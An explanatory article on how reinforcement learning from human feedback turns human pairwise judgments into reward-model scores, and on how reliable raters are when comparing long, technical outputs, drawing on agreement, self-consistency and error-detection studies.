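# Human preference judgments of complex AI outputs: how reliable they are and how to train on them

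## What preference learning asks of a human rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. A person reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write a program to check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a summary is fair.

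In early work on preference learning, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and had them pick the better one. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the average choice took three to five. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to language models, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their method became standard, and developers have since added other kinds of training to it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes RLHF as one stage among several, alongside training on automatic checks of correctness in fields such as mathematics. AI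 models now also give many of the judgments that people used to give, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The rater is the person who makes the judgment (papers also say annotator, labeller or evaluator). The outputs raters judge have changed a good deal since the robot clips. Many are now complex, meaning that nobody can judge them properly at a glance, because they are long or technical, or need checking against something outside the text.

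Suppose a health official asks a language model whether low-emission zones, which keep older vehicles out of city centres, reduce hospital admissions for asthma. The model writes two reports of 2,500 words each. Report A is correct but plain, with long paragraphs and a hesitant conclusion that any reduction is small. Report B is polished, with a summary box, a table and thirty references, but its central claim that the zones cut admissions by a third is false. The figure comes from a study that measured a fall in nitrogen dioxide, not in admissions. Raters often face this kind of choice. Reading both reports once takes twenty minutes at 250 words a minute, and the rater would still have to open the study to find the error in B.

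### From two outputs to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow requests to some degree. To make one, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts (the requests a model receives).

The next step is to collect comparisons. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can yield two different outputs. The rater reads both and picks one, and the choice becomes a preference label, which records that one output is better than the other for that prompt. If the rater picks report B, the label contains the prompt, both texts and the choice of B. It omits the rater's reason, which page led to the choice, and whether the rater opened the study. Some projects also record how strongly the rater preferred the winner, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this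 to a win or loss before training.

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and collected comparisons for 33,000 prompts. To save time, they asked each contractor to rank between four and nine outputs at once. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The comparisons from one ranking are not independent, because a contractor who misreads the prompt bases all of them on that misreading.

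The developer then fits the reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. Once fitted, the reward model can score outputs that no person has seen, which makes the method affordable. The final stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

In that final stage the language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The quantity it maximises is the score minus a penalty:

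score(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that output, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the starting model. It is partly meant to keep the model producing the kind of outputs the reward model learned from, for which the scores can be expected to be meaningful. The developer can then sample new outputs from the improved model, collect new comparisons and repeat the process.

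*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a variant without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. The rater's job does not change, because the method uses the same preference labels and, in its standard form, the same assumption about how raters choose.

### How choices become scores

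That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a hidden strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. If an output with score r has strength e^r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is one half. If A's score is 1.0 higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

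The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both leaves it unchanged, so you can't tell from a score of 4.2 alone whether a report is any good. The difference predicts how often raters will pick one output over the other, which is not a measure of quality in the everyday sense. The formula gives the same 73% whether every rater leans mildly towards A or about three in four are certain of A and the rest are certain of B.

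To find the scores, the developer minimises a loss, a number that is large when the reward model predicts the labels badly. For a single label it is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

with the natural logarithm. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compares several versions of this loss, gives values for typical cases. When the reward model already scores the preferred output 1.0 higher, the loss is 0.313. When it scores it 1.0 lower, the loss is 1.313, and at 3.0 lower it is 3.049. Training raises the score of whatever raters preferred and lowers the score of whatever they rejected, and it pushes harder where the reward model had the order wrong. If most raters pick report B, then B's score has to rise above A's for the loss to fall. Nothing in the expression refers to hospital admissions.

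Few people who use the Bradley–Terry formula treat it as a theory of the mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process and denies that it implies human values are literally a single number. One mismatch with human behaviour was clear from the start. Under the formula, the chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap widens, but people still sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that correction, the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, and a gap of 1.0 gives 71% instead of 73%.

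This matters for reports A and B because the formula assumes that raters disagree almost only when two outputs are close in quality. That is often reasonable, since *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that raters make more errors when the preference is slight than when one output is much better. But A and B are not close in quality to anyone who knows what the study measured, and a rater who chooses B is not doing so because the two seem nearly equal. The reward model cannot distinguish this kind of disagreement from disagreement over a close call.

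### What has to be true of the rater

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind this pipeline: each rater has a preference between the outputs, the task captures that preference, and aggregation (pooling many labels) recovers the true signal where raters disagree.

They regard the assumptions as a fair approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold lasting views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. Disagreement is then mostly noise, and more labels will remove it. A question such as "which of these two translations leaves out a sentence?" probably comes close to meeting these conditions, while "which of these reports is better?" is further from meeting them. Raters who click the same button may mean that the report is more useful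 to the official, more careful, or easier to read.

Most of the criticism so far has been aimed at research on pooling, where critics point out that disagreement can reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues think the other two assumptions should be examined first, since there is little point in refining how to combine answers that were never preferences. That order seems right, and unaided raters contradict themselves often enough to make this a practical problem. Pooling still needs attention, though, because for long outputs it can do harm even when every rater has a firm preference and reports it faithfully, as the arithmetic below shows.

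### Agreement, consistency and accuracy

Papers that report on the quality of preference labels use several measures, and readers easily take one for another.

Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. This raw figure includes agreement by chance, since two people tossing coins would agree on about half of all two-way choices.

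Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement observed beyond chance, divided by the most that could have been observed beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far raters' agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, each picks the left-hand output 50 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. By chance they would both pick left on a quarter of the pairs and both pick right on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If both raters instead pick the longer output in 90 of the pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 86% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22.

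The correction also allows comparisons between tasks with different numbers of options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where they would agree 25% of the time by chance. Their raw agreement was lower than that of InstructGPT's contractors, but if every option is chosen equally often, the kappas are similar, at about 0.47 for the researchers and 0.45 for the contractors.

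Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgment on the same item later (survey researchers call it test–retest reliability). Measuring it takes only one rater, but it limits how much agreement to expect between two, because people who cannot reproduce their own choices are unlikely to reproduce a colleague's. A rater who answers identically every time may still be judging the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who understands "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else.

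Accuracy is the share of labels that match a gold label, the best available answer to what the judgment should have been. Gold labels come from tests, proofs or experts who took their time. They are expensive, so many projects report only agreement. Even an accurate label means only that one output is better than the other, and as Lambert points out, the preferred output is often incorrect. When a rater compares two false reports, an accurate label still rewards one of them.

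The "accuracy" of a reward model also needs careful interpretation, because it measures agreement with raters and would be just as high if the raters were wrong. Ouyang and colleagues report that their model predicted the choices of contractors in the training group 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors left out of training 69.6% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* similarly warns that a final evaluation by the same pool of raters who supplied the training labels shows that the model fits those raters, but doesn't show whether their judgments capture what anybody cares about.

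Raters can agree with one another and repeat their own judgments consistently, yet still be inaccurate. Suppose ten raters compare the two reports and nine choose B, although A is better. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 36 agree, which is 80%. If each rater makes the same choice a month later, self-consistency is 100%, but accuracy is 10% because only one rater chose A.

The same thing happens across a whole dataset. If each rater is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which fits either p = 0.84 or p = 0.16, and the agreement rate alone can't determine which is correct. For everyday requests 0.84 is much more plausible, and the calculation isn't a finding about those contractors. But for a set of prompts where the wrong answer usually looks better, 0.16 is a realistic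 possibility. Pooling judgments would then make things worse, because a majority of three raters is right only 7% of the time if p is 0.16, compared with 93% if p is 0.84.

### Four ways a label can fail

A wrong or empty label can have several causes, and the remedy for one is often useless against another.

Random errors have no consistent direction. For example, a rater who prefers A might confuse the two windows and click B, or lose track partway through a long output and guess. Another rater, or the same rater on another day, probably won't make the same mistake on the same pair. Random error therefore lowers both agreement between raters and each rater's self-consistency, which makes it easy to notice. Extra labels can correct for it, and the number needed is predictable.

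Systematic error is error that most raters share. Report B's summary box, table and thirty references are surface features, which a reader can see without checking the content. If they sway one rater, they will probably sway the next, so extra labels only add confidence in the wrong answer. Agreement between raters and each rater's self-consistency can both be high despite this error, so detecting it requires a gold label.

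Raters may also choose wrongly because they lack information. A conscientious rater who distrusts glossy reports may still choose B because the study is behind a paywall, because the job allows only ten minutes, or because their training never explained why a fall in nitrogen dioxide is not a fall in admissions. Raters can also lack information about the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts they judged, and could only infer from the text what the customer had wanted. In the data, this failure can look like either of the previous two, since raters who lack the facts may guess, which looks random, or rely on appearances, which looks systematic. It should be kept separate because it needs a different remedy. Warning raters about polish does not help if they cannot see the study, but giving them access to it might settle the matter in a minute.

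Finally, the rater may have no preference to report. Most raters asked to compare a report with a copy that has two background paragraphs in a different order will pick one, because the form requires an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a "non-attitude", a term from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 found that many survey respondents gave almost unrelated answers to the same policy question at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and which carries some weak information about the person's values. A non-attitude has no correct label, so the rater's answer can't be counted as an error.

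Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating all of this as noise, because a response with no information in it calls for different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording, and a single noise distribution doesn't distinguish the two. They accept that richer models exist, such as those that give every rater and every item its own error rate. The objection is stronger still for missing information, since no error rate fitted to the labels can supply what the study measured.

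Giving raters more options than A or B can capture some of the difference. Christiano and colleagues also let their contractors say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The reward model learned ties as an even split, and pairs marked as incomparable never entered the database. When a rater has to choose A or B, the record is the same whether the choice was based on knowledge, on the summary box or on nothing.

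## How consistent unaided raters are

When two people compare the same pair of long outputs without help from a model, they usually pick the same one 55% to 85% of the time. Much of that variation comes from how researchers count ties and how different the outputs were, so low agreement is weaker evidence of careless raters than it seems.

Early RLHF projects reported similar agreement rates on more everyday material. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Since then, outputs have grown longer and raters more specialised.

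### Agreement on reports, proposals and professional work

Deep-research systems search the web or a library of papers and write up what they find. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons between such reports. Human reviewers and a model first removed reports with evident factual errors or muddled citations and kept only the two best for each question, so most of the comparisons were close. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* by Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), specialists took 45 to 50 minutes to award gold, silver and bronze to a set of three reports.

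In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), working computer scientists compared research proposals written by models. The study also included small pilots with biologists and physicists. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and took more than an hour per comparison on average.

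| Study | Raters | Outputs compared | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 16 people with at least a master's degree, three or more per pair | 5,651 pairs of research reports | None: raters had to pick one | 71.4% (kappa 0.428) |
| Hwang and colleagues | 5 specialists, two per comparison | 600 pairs of research reports | Allowed; a tie against a win counts as disagreement | 55.0% |
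| Chen and colleagues, main study | 105 computer scientists, at least two per pair | 3,888 pairs of research proposals | Allowed; half a vote to each side | 56.8% (alpha 0.61) |
| Chen and colleagues, pilots | 4 biologists and 4 physicists | Research proposals, about 50 comparisons per expert | Allowed | 54.3% in biology, 54.2% in physics |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the relevant occupation, three per model output | Finished work from 220 tasks | Allowed | 71% |

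Hwang and colleagues also gathered the agreement figures published for other benchmarks of research reports. These range from 68% for OpenScholar and 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench to 84% for ResearchQA, compared with 55% for Hwang and colleagues' own benchmark. The range excludes DeepResearchGym, whose developers reported a kappa of 0.87 instead of a percentage. For an evenly split two-way choice, that kappa would equal about 93% agreement.

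These agreement rates depend on the reports being compared as well as on the raters. Hwang and colleagues tested six systems, including several of similar quality. When they kept only a strong, a middling and a weak one, the same experts agreed substantially more often. Filling a dataset with easy pairs therefore raises its agreement rate. Lv and colleagues deliberately did the opposite, because they thought obvious pairs teach a model little.

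Ties make the figures even harder to compare, because a third option gives two raters another way to differ. Hwang and colleagues used a strict rule that counts it as disagreement when one expert calls two reports equal and another slightly prefers one of them. They report that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% when such cases earn half credit. Half credit can't produce that increase, since giving it to all of the remaining 45% would raise agreement only to 77.5%. If these one-sided ties earned full credit, they made up about 28% of the comparisons, and the experts chose opposite reports in only about 17%, compared with the 45% counted as disagreements under the strict rule.

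The figures from Chen and colleagues are stranger, because they combine an agreement rate of 56.8% with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, but it works for any number of raters and lets the analyst treat some disagreements as smaller than others. If the analyst places a tie halfway between "A wins" and "B wins", a disagreement between a tie and a win counts a quarter as much as one between a win and a loss. A dataset in which one rater often calls a tie and another picks a winner could therefore have low agreement but a fairly high alpha.

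This seems to explain only part of the gap. Ties made up 10.6% of the votes on overall quality, so in at most 21% of comparisons did only one of the two experts call a tie. In at least 22%, then, the experts chose opposite proposals, which puts alpha at about 0.4 at best. If a tie counts as a third answer rather than as halfway between the two proposals, the chance-corrected figure falls to about 0.27. Unless the pairs with a second reader contained far more ties than the rest, the raw 56.8% is the safer number to use, and it is low.

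The proportion of ties also depends on the raters and what they are judging. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on long answers to scientific questions. About 8% were ties, and in another 3% the researcher judged both answers bad. A project that forces raters to choose would record all of these votes as ordinary preferences.

### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

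For a two-way choice without ties, the earlier formula for agreement, a² + (1 − a)², also works in reverse. If every rater is right with the same probability a, errors are independent and raters are right more often than wrong, then

a = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

The 71.4% agreement rate that Lv and colleagues report corresponds to raters who are each right with probability a of about 83%. The majority vote of three such raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 92%. On this reading, raters who disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs can still produce a good dataset if several of them judge each pair.

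The kappa of 0.428 adds no information beyond the agreement rate, because for an even two-way choice kappa equals 2 × agreement − 1, the quantity under the square root.

The result depends heavily on the calculation's assumptions, including that all pairs are equally hard, which isn't true of real pairs. If 43% of the pairs had an obvious winner and raters guessed on the rest, they would again agree 71.4% of the time, but a single rater would be right on only 71% of pairs. A majority of three would do no better, because it would still be guessing on the pairs without an obvious winner. The table compares this case with the first one and with two cases of shared error, where some pairs mislead every rater in the same direction.

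| How the errors arise | Agreement | One rater is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all pairs equally hard | 71.4% | 83% | 92% |
| 43% of pairs obvious, guessing on the rest | 71.4% | 71% | 71% |
| 10% of pairs mislead everyone, independent errors on the rest | 86.6% | 83% | 88% |
| 20% of pairs mislead everyone, independent errors on the rest | 71.4% | 61% | 69% |

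Shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy. If every rater misjudges the same 10% of pairs, individual accuracy can match the first row while agreement is 15 percentage points higher, but the majority vote is less accurate. Adding more raters cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 90%. Reports A and B would be among the misjudged pairs if most raters trust the polished one.

Three rows of the table have the same agreement rate, and the rate alone doesn't show which of them describes a real dataset. For the reports that Lv and colleagues collected, the filter presumably removed the crudest errors, but a report based on a misread study, like the one behind report B's central claim, could well survive because the error is not evident. The instructions then asked raters to weigh usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. A 92% accurate majority is therefore the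 optimistic end of what a 71.4% agreement rate allows.

"Right" also may not have a single meaning for such outputs. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall rankings with the same expert's ratings of particular qualities. One expert's preferences followed the text's relevance and coverage of the topic, while another put much more weight on whether the cited sources supported the claims. Two such experts can disagree about a pair without either being mistaken, and no single value of a describes them both.

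### Human agreement as an upper bound

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the most a model could reach. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI rater marks professional work against pass-or-fail criteria, calls the 99.8% agreement among its human raters a "ceiling" and reports that the AI rater's 96.2% agreement is 96.4% of that ceiling. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly describe their automated grader, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, as only 5% below the 71% agreement between experts.

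A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. If raters are each right about 83% of the time and make independent errors, they agree with each other 71.4% of the time, but a model that is always right agrees with each of them about 83% of the time. Two raters agree less often because either of them can be wrong.

The rate at which raters agree with each other is a minimum, not a maximum, for how often the best possible model could agree with a rater. This holds without assuming that either output is right. Take one pair of outputs, A and B, and let p be the share of raters who would pick B. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is the average of p and 1 − p, weighted by p and 1 − p themselves. A model that always picks the more popular output agrees with a random rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. An average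 can't exceed the larger of the two numbers averaged, so this model agrees with a random rater at least as often as another rater does. The two rates are equal only if raters are unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

In some published results, models already exceed the supposed limit by agreeing with people more often than people agree with one another. In the figures Hwang and colleagues gathered, DeepResearch Bench's AI rater agreed with people 71.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, reports human agreement near 80% on 300 pairs and agreement between people and models as high as 90%.

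A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other without judging better than they do. In the earlier example, nine of ten raters preferred report B, so 80% of rater pairs agreed. A model that always chose B would agree with 90% of the raters, even though B is the wrong choice.

The point makes little difference for *MKA*, because its three raters were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria. Narrow pass-or-fail questions evidently leave much less room for disagreement than asking which output is better. The point matters more for an agreement rate like 71%. If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, the experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' data are right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%, so the five-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about eight points in accuracy.

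High reliability figures can also describe averages instead of individual labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, splits its raters' judgments into random halves, estimates which ad placements people prefer from each half, and reports a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975, which it notes is not a ceiling on performance. When Chen and colleagues dropped half of their experts at random, the ranking of systems barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.98, although pairs of those experts agreed on individual proposals only 56.8% of the time. Thousands of inconsistent votes can therefore rank two dozen systems quite well. The ranking still contains any error that the experts share, and its stability doesn't make an individual vote reliable.

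### The same rater three days later

If raters cannot reproduce their own choices after a few days, that inconsistency is enough to explain why they disagree with each other. Few projects that work with preference labels publish a test of whether raters repeat their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one, as part of a study of whether chatbot users like answers that draw on what the system remembers about them. The participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, so any inconsistency cannot be blamed on not knowing what the user had wanted.

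Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0%. The result depended on how strongly they had felt the first time:

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

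The sample is small, so a rough 95% interval for the overall figure runs from 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because only ten people produced all the judgments. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. Raters could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 failures may be switches to a tie rather than reversals. On the other hand, three days is a short gap, and anyone who remembered a pair probably looked more consistent than they would have after a month.

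Taken at face value, though, a repeat rate of 68% could account for much of the disagreement in the first table. If a rater has one settled preference per pair and misses it at random on each occasion, the same formula applies, and each judgment matches the settled preference 80% of the time. Two raters with identical tastes and that much random error would agree on only 68% of pairs, which is not far from what Lv and colleagues and Patwardhan and colleagues found between different people. The tasks differ too much to conclude that tastes hardly matter, but these datasets may contain less real difference of opinion than the agreement rates suggest.

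The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on pairs where the participant had called one answer much better, which left 291 of the 673 usable judgments that favoured one side. This is a reasonable way to get cleaner labels, but it leaves fewer close calls in the test set.

Raters can be more consistent when asked a different question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first. This is a lenient test, since someone who first gave a 3 could then give a 2, 3 or 4 and still pass. Different raters in the study agreed more about similarity of form (a rank correlation of 0.69) than about similarity of meaning (0.45), which is some reason to expect more agreement about surface features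 than about content.

### When there may be no preference to repeat

A rater who gives an unstable answer may have made a mistake or may never have had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize the second possibility in the ICML 2026 version of their paper, now titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They sort unstable responses into types, each with its own history of research in the behavioural sciences.

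Converse found that some people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and he called these answers non-attitudes. According to later work, they answer because they want to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

The idea that people construct preferences on the spot comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people do not carry a complete ranking of options in their heads. Some of the best evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated with gambles in 1971. People would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. If they had a stable ranking, choosing and pricing should have put the bets in the same order.

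Ghafouri and colleagues add measurement artifacts, which occur when the process of collecting the answer fails, for example because the rater skipped the text or confused the ends of the scale. Their last category is genuine preferences, some of which are still unsettled. They would discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and fix the form or screen the raters where they find artifacts.

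To look for these types in real data, they searched two datasets for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a scale that runs to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. A gap of at least 15 points between the two scores counted as an inconsistency. The scores were inconsistent for 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% of those in PluriHarms (240 of 673).

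Of the 136 PRISM cases, 44 involved the same prompt, response and model. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader might find either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

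PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons on those pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The most extreme rater scored one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rephrased version at 0.

The results on harm labels matter most in practice. Raters with below-median inconsistency scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These results suggest that inconsistency biases the pooled label towards leniency rather than only adding noise around the true average.

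Much of this evidence is thinner than the headline numbers suggest:

- **The repeated items.** The 44 cases are only those in which the scores already differed by 15 points or more. The 57% that count as non-attitudes is a share of the failures, and gives no estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all labels. In PluriHarms, everything rests on seven pairs of prompts.
- **What counts as the same item.** The researchers themselves judged that four of those seven pairs differed in harmfulness, so some of the 36% is raters noticing a real difference. Some PRISM exchanges plainly came from the middle of a conversation. One rater gave 100 and 50 to the same "You're welcome!" reply, but the advice that came before it may have differed.
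- **The classification.** The researchers sorted the cases themselves. The rater who gave "Hello" a 10 may have had no attitude, or may have misread the scale.
- **The threshold.** Fifteen points is roughly one standard deviation of the raters' own score shifts. If the shifts follow a normal curve, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation whatever its size, so rates of 20% and 36% partly reflect where the line was drawn.
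- **Scores instead of choices.** A rater whose scores drift by 20 points may still put two outputs in the same order every time. The findings carry over to pairwise labels only by analogy.

The link between consistency and severity in the harm ratings may come partly from the limits of the scale, because a rater who gives almost every prompt 95 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. The abstract describes the 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes, but in the analysis it is the difference between two halves of the raters. Removing one half would move the average by about half as much. There is also no gold label for harm, so a flipped verdict is not necessarily a corrected one.

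Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They chose the two datasets because the better-known ones rarely ask the same person to judge the same output twice, a fair criticism of the field. They argue that the threshold marks a substantial divergence rather than ordinary noise. They concede that classification takes judgment and that non-attitudes overlap heavily with constructed preferences. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with wording and content. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a project could not use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

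They also agree with defenders of current practice that a rater who prefers A 75% of the time has a weak preference, and that training on it can be sensible. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the failures are in practice or whether filtering by consistency improves the reward model.

The taxonomy seems more valuable than the percentages. It also suggests which problems to expect with long outputs. A rater comparing reports A and B has plenty to form a view about, so a pure non-attitude is less likely than with "Hello". A constructed preference is more likely. For example, the rater might prefer A on Monday for its careful conclusion and B on Thursday for its useful table. Showing some raters the same pair twice would be an easy way to detect this, though it would miss a rater who trusts the table both times.

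## What raters overlook in long and technical outputs

Raters can agree with one another, and with their own earlier judgments, and still be wrong. Comparisons with gold labels, or something close to them, suggest that people notice what is visible in the text, such as a refusal or a muddled structure, but miss much of what they would have to look up. A confident tone in the output makes them miss more of it.

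### Which errors lower an overall score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study of what a single quality score captures. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error. These included factual errors, misrepresenting the request (labelled "inconsistency" in the paper), irrelevance, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models.

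The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the first group's scores from the second group's error marks. Each weight is an estimate of how far the score falls when that type of error is present. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much lower weights. Four error types had no weight, but they were the rarest, so the result doesn't show that raters are indifferent to them.

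A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters don't mind them or that raters don't notice them. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because the first group couldn't penalize errors they hadn't seen. The second group also made mistakes when marking errors, which tends to make the estimated weight smaller.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more recent data, a collection of 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, many of them inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In a model fitted to a sample of about 5,000 comparisons, coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factual accuracy 0.05. The low weight for accuracy may partly reflect poor measurement, since software scored all of these qualities, or pairs whose answers were about equally accurate. The model picked the preferred answer only 68%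 of the time.

### The same errors in confident and hesitant text

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Such instructions can change how many errors an output actually contains, so the researchers checked about 300 outputs themselves and used their own labels as the expert standard. The table shows the share of outputs that the raters and the researchers each marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

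| Tone of the output | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. Even if all their marks were correct, they caught at most 9% of the errors in the assertive outputs and at most 57% in the hesitant ones. The hesitant outputs probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

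Majority voting may have made the crowdworkers look worse than they were individually. In the first experiment, four people judged each output and the majority decided. The second used a similar procedure. If each person catches an error with probability q, independently of the others, and a two–two tie counts as half, the group catches it with probability 3q² − 2q³. Under these assumptions, a group rate of 9% corresponds to about 18% for one person.

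The expert labels are the weak point of the study. The researchers who designed the experiment supplied the labels themselves, and they could inevitably tell how assertive a text sounded. They describe their labels as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. The samples were also small, since the percentages fit 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 hesitant ones. That difference could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% within the assertive outputs is much too large to be chance, but it still depends on the researchers' labels being right.

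Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), as did complexity of language (0.53). The researchers point out that the causal direction is unclear, because a better answer may sound more assured. The instruction to be assertive raised scores only slightly, while hesitant outputs received the worst scores of any style. The hesitant instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which may account for some of the penalty. Raters seem to punish hesitation more than they reward confidence. That would count against report A, whose conclusion is hesitant because the evidence is inconclusive.

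### How an overall impression spreads

As an attention check in their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues included outputs that answered a different request from the one shown. Crowdworkers rated these outputs below the ones next to them more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the crowdworkers were reading what they rated. They correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, and they didn't mark them down for formatting or repetition.

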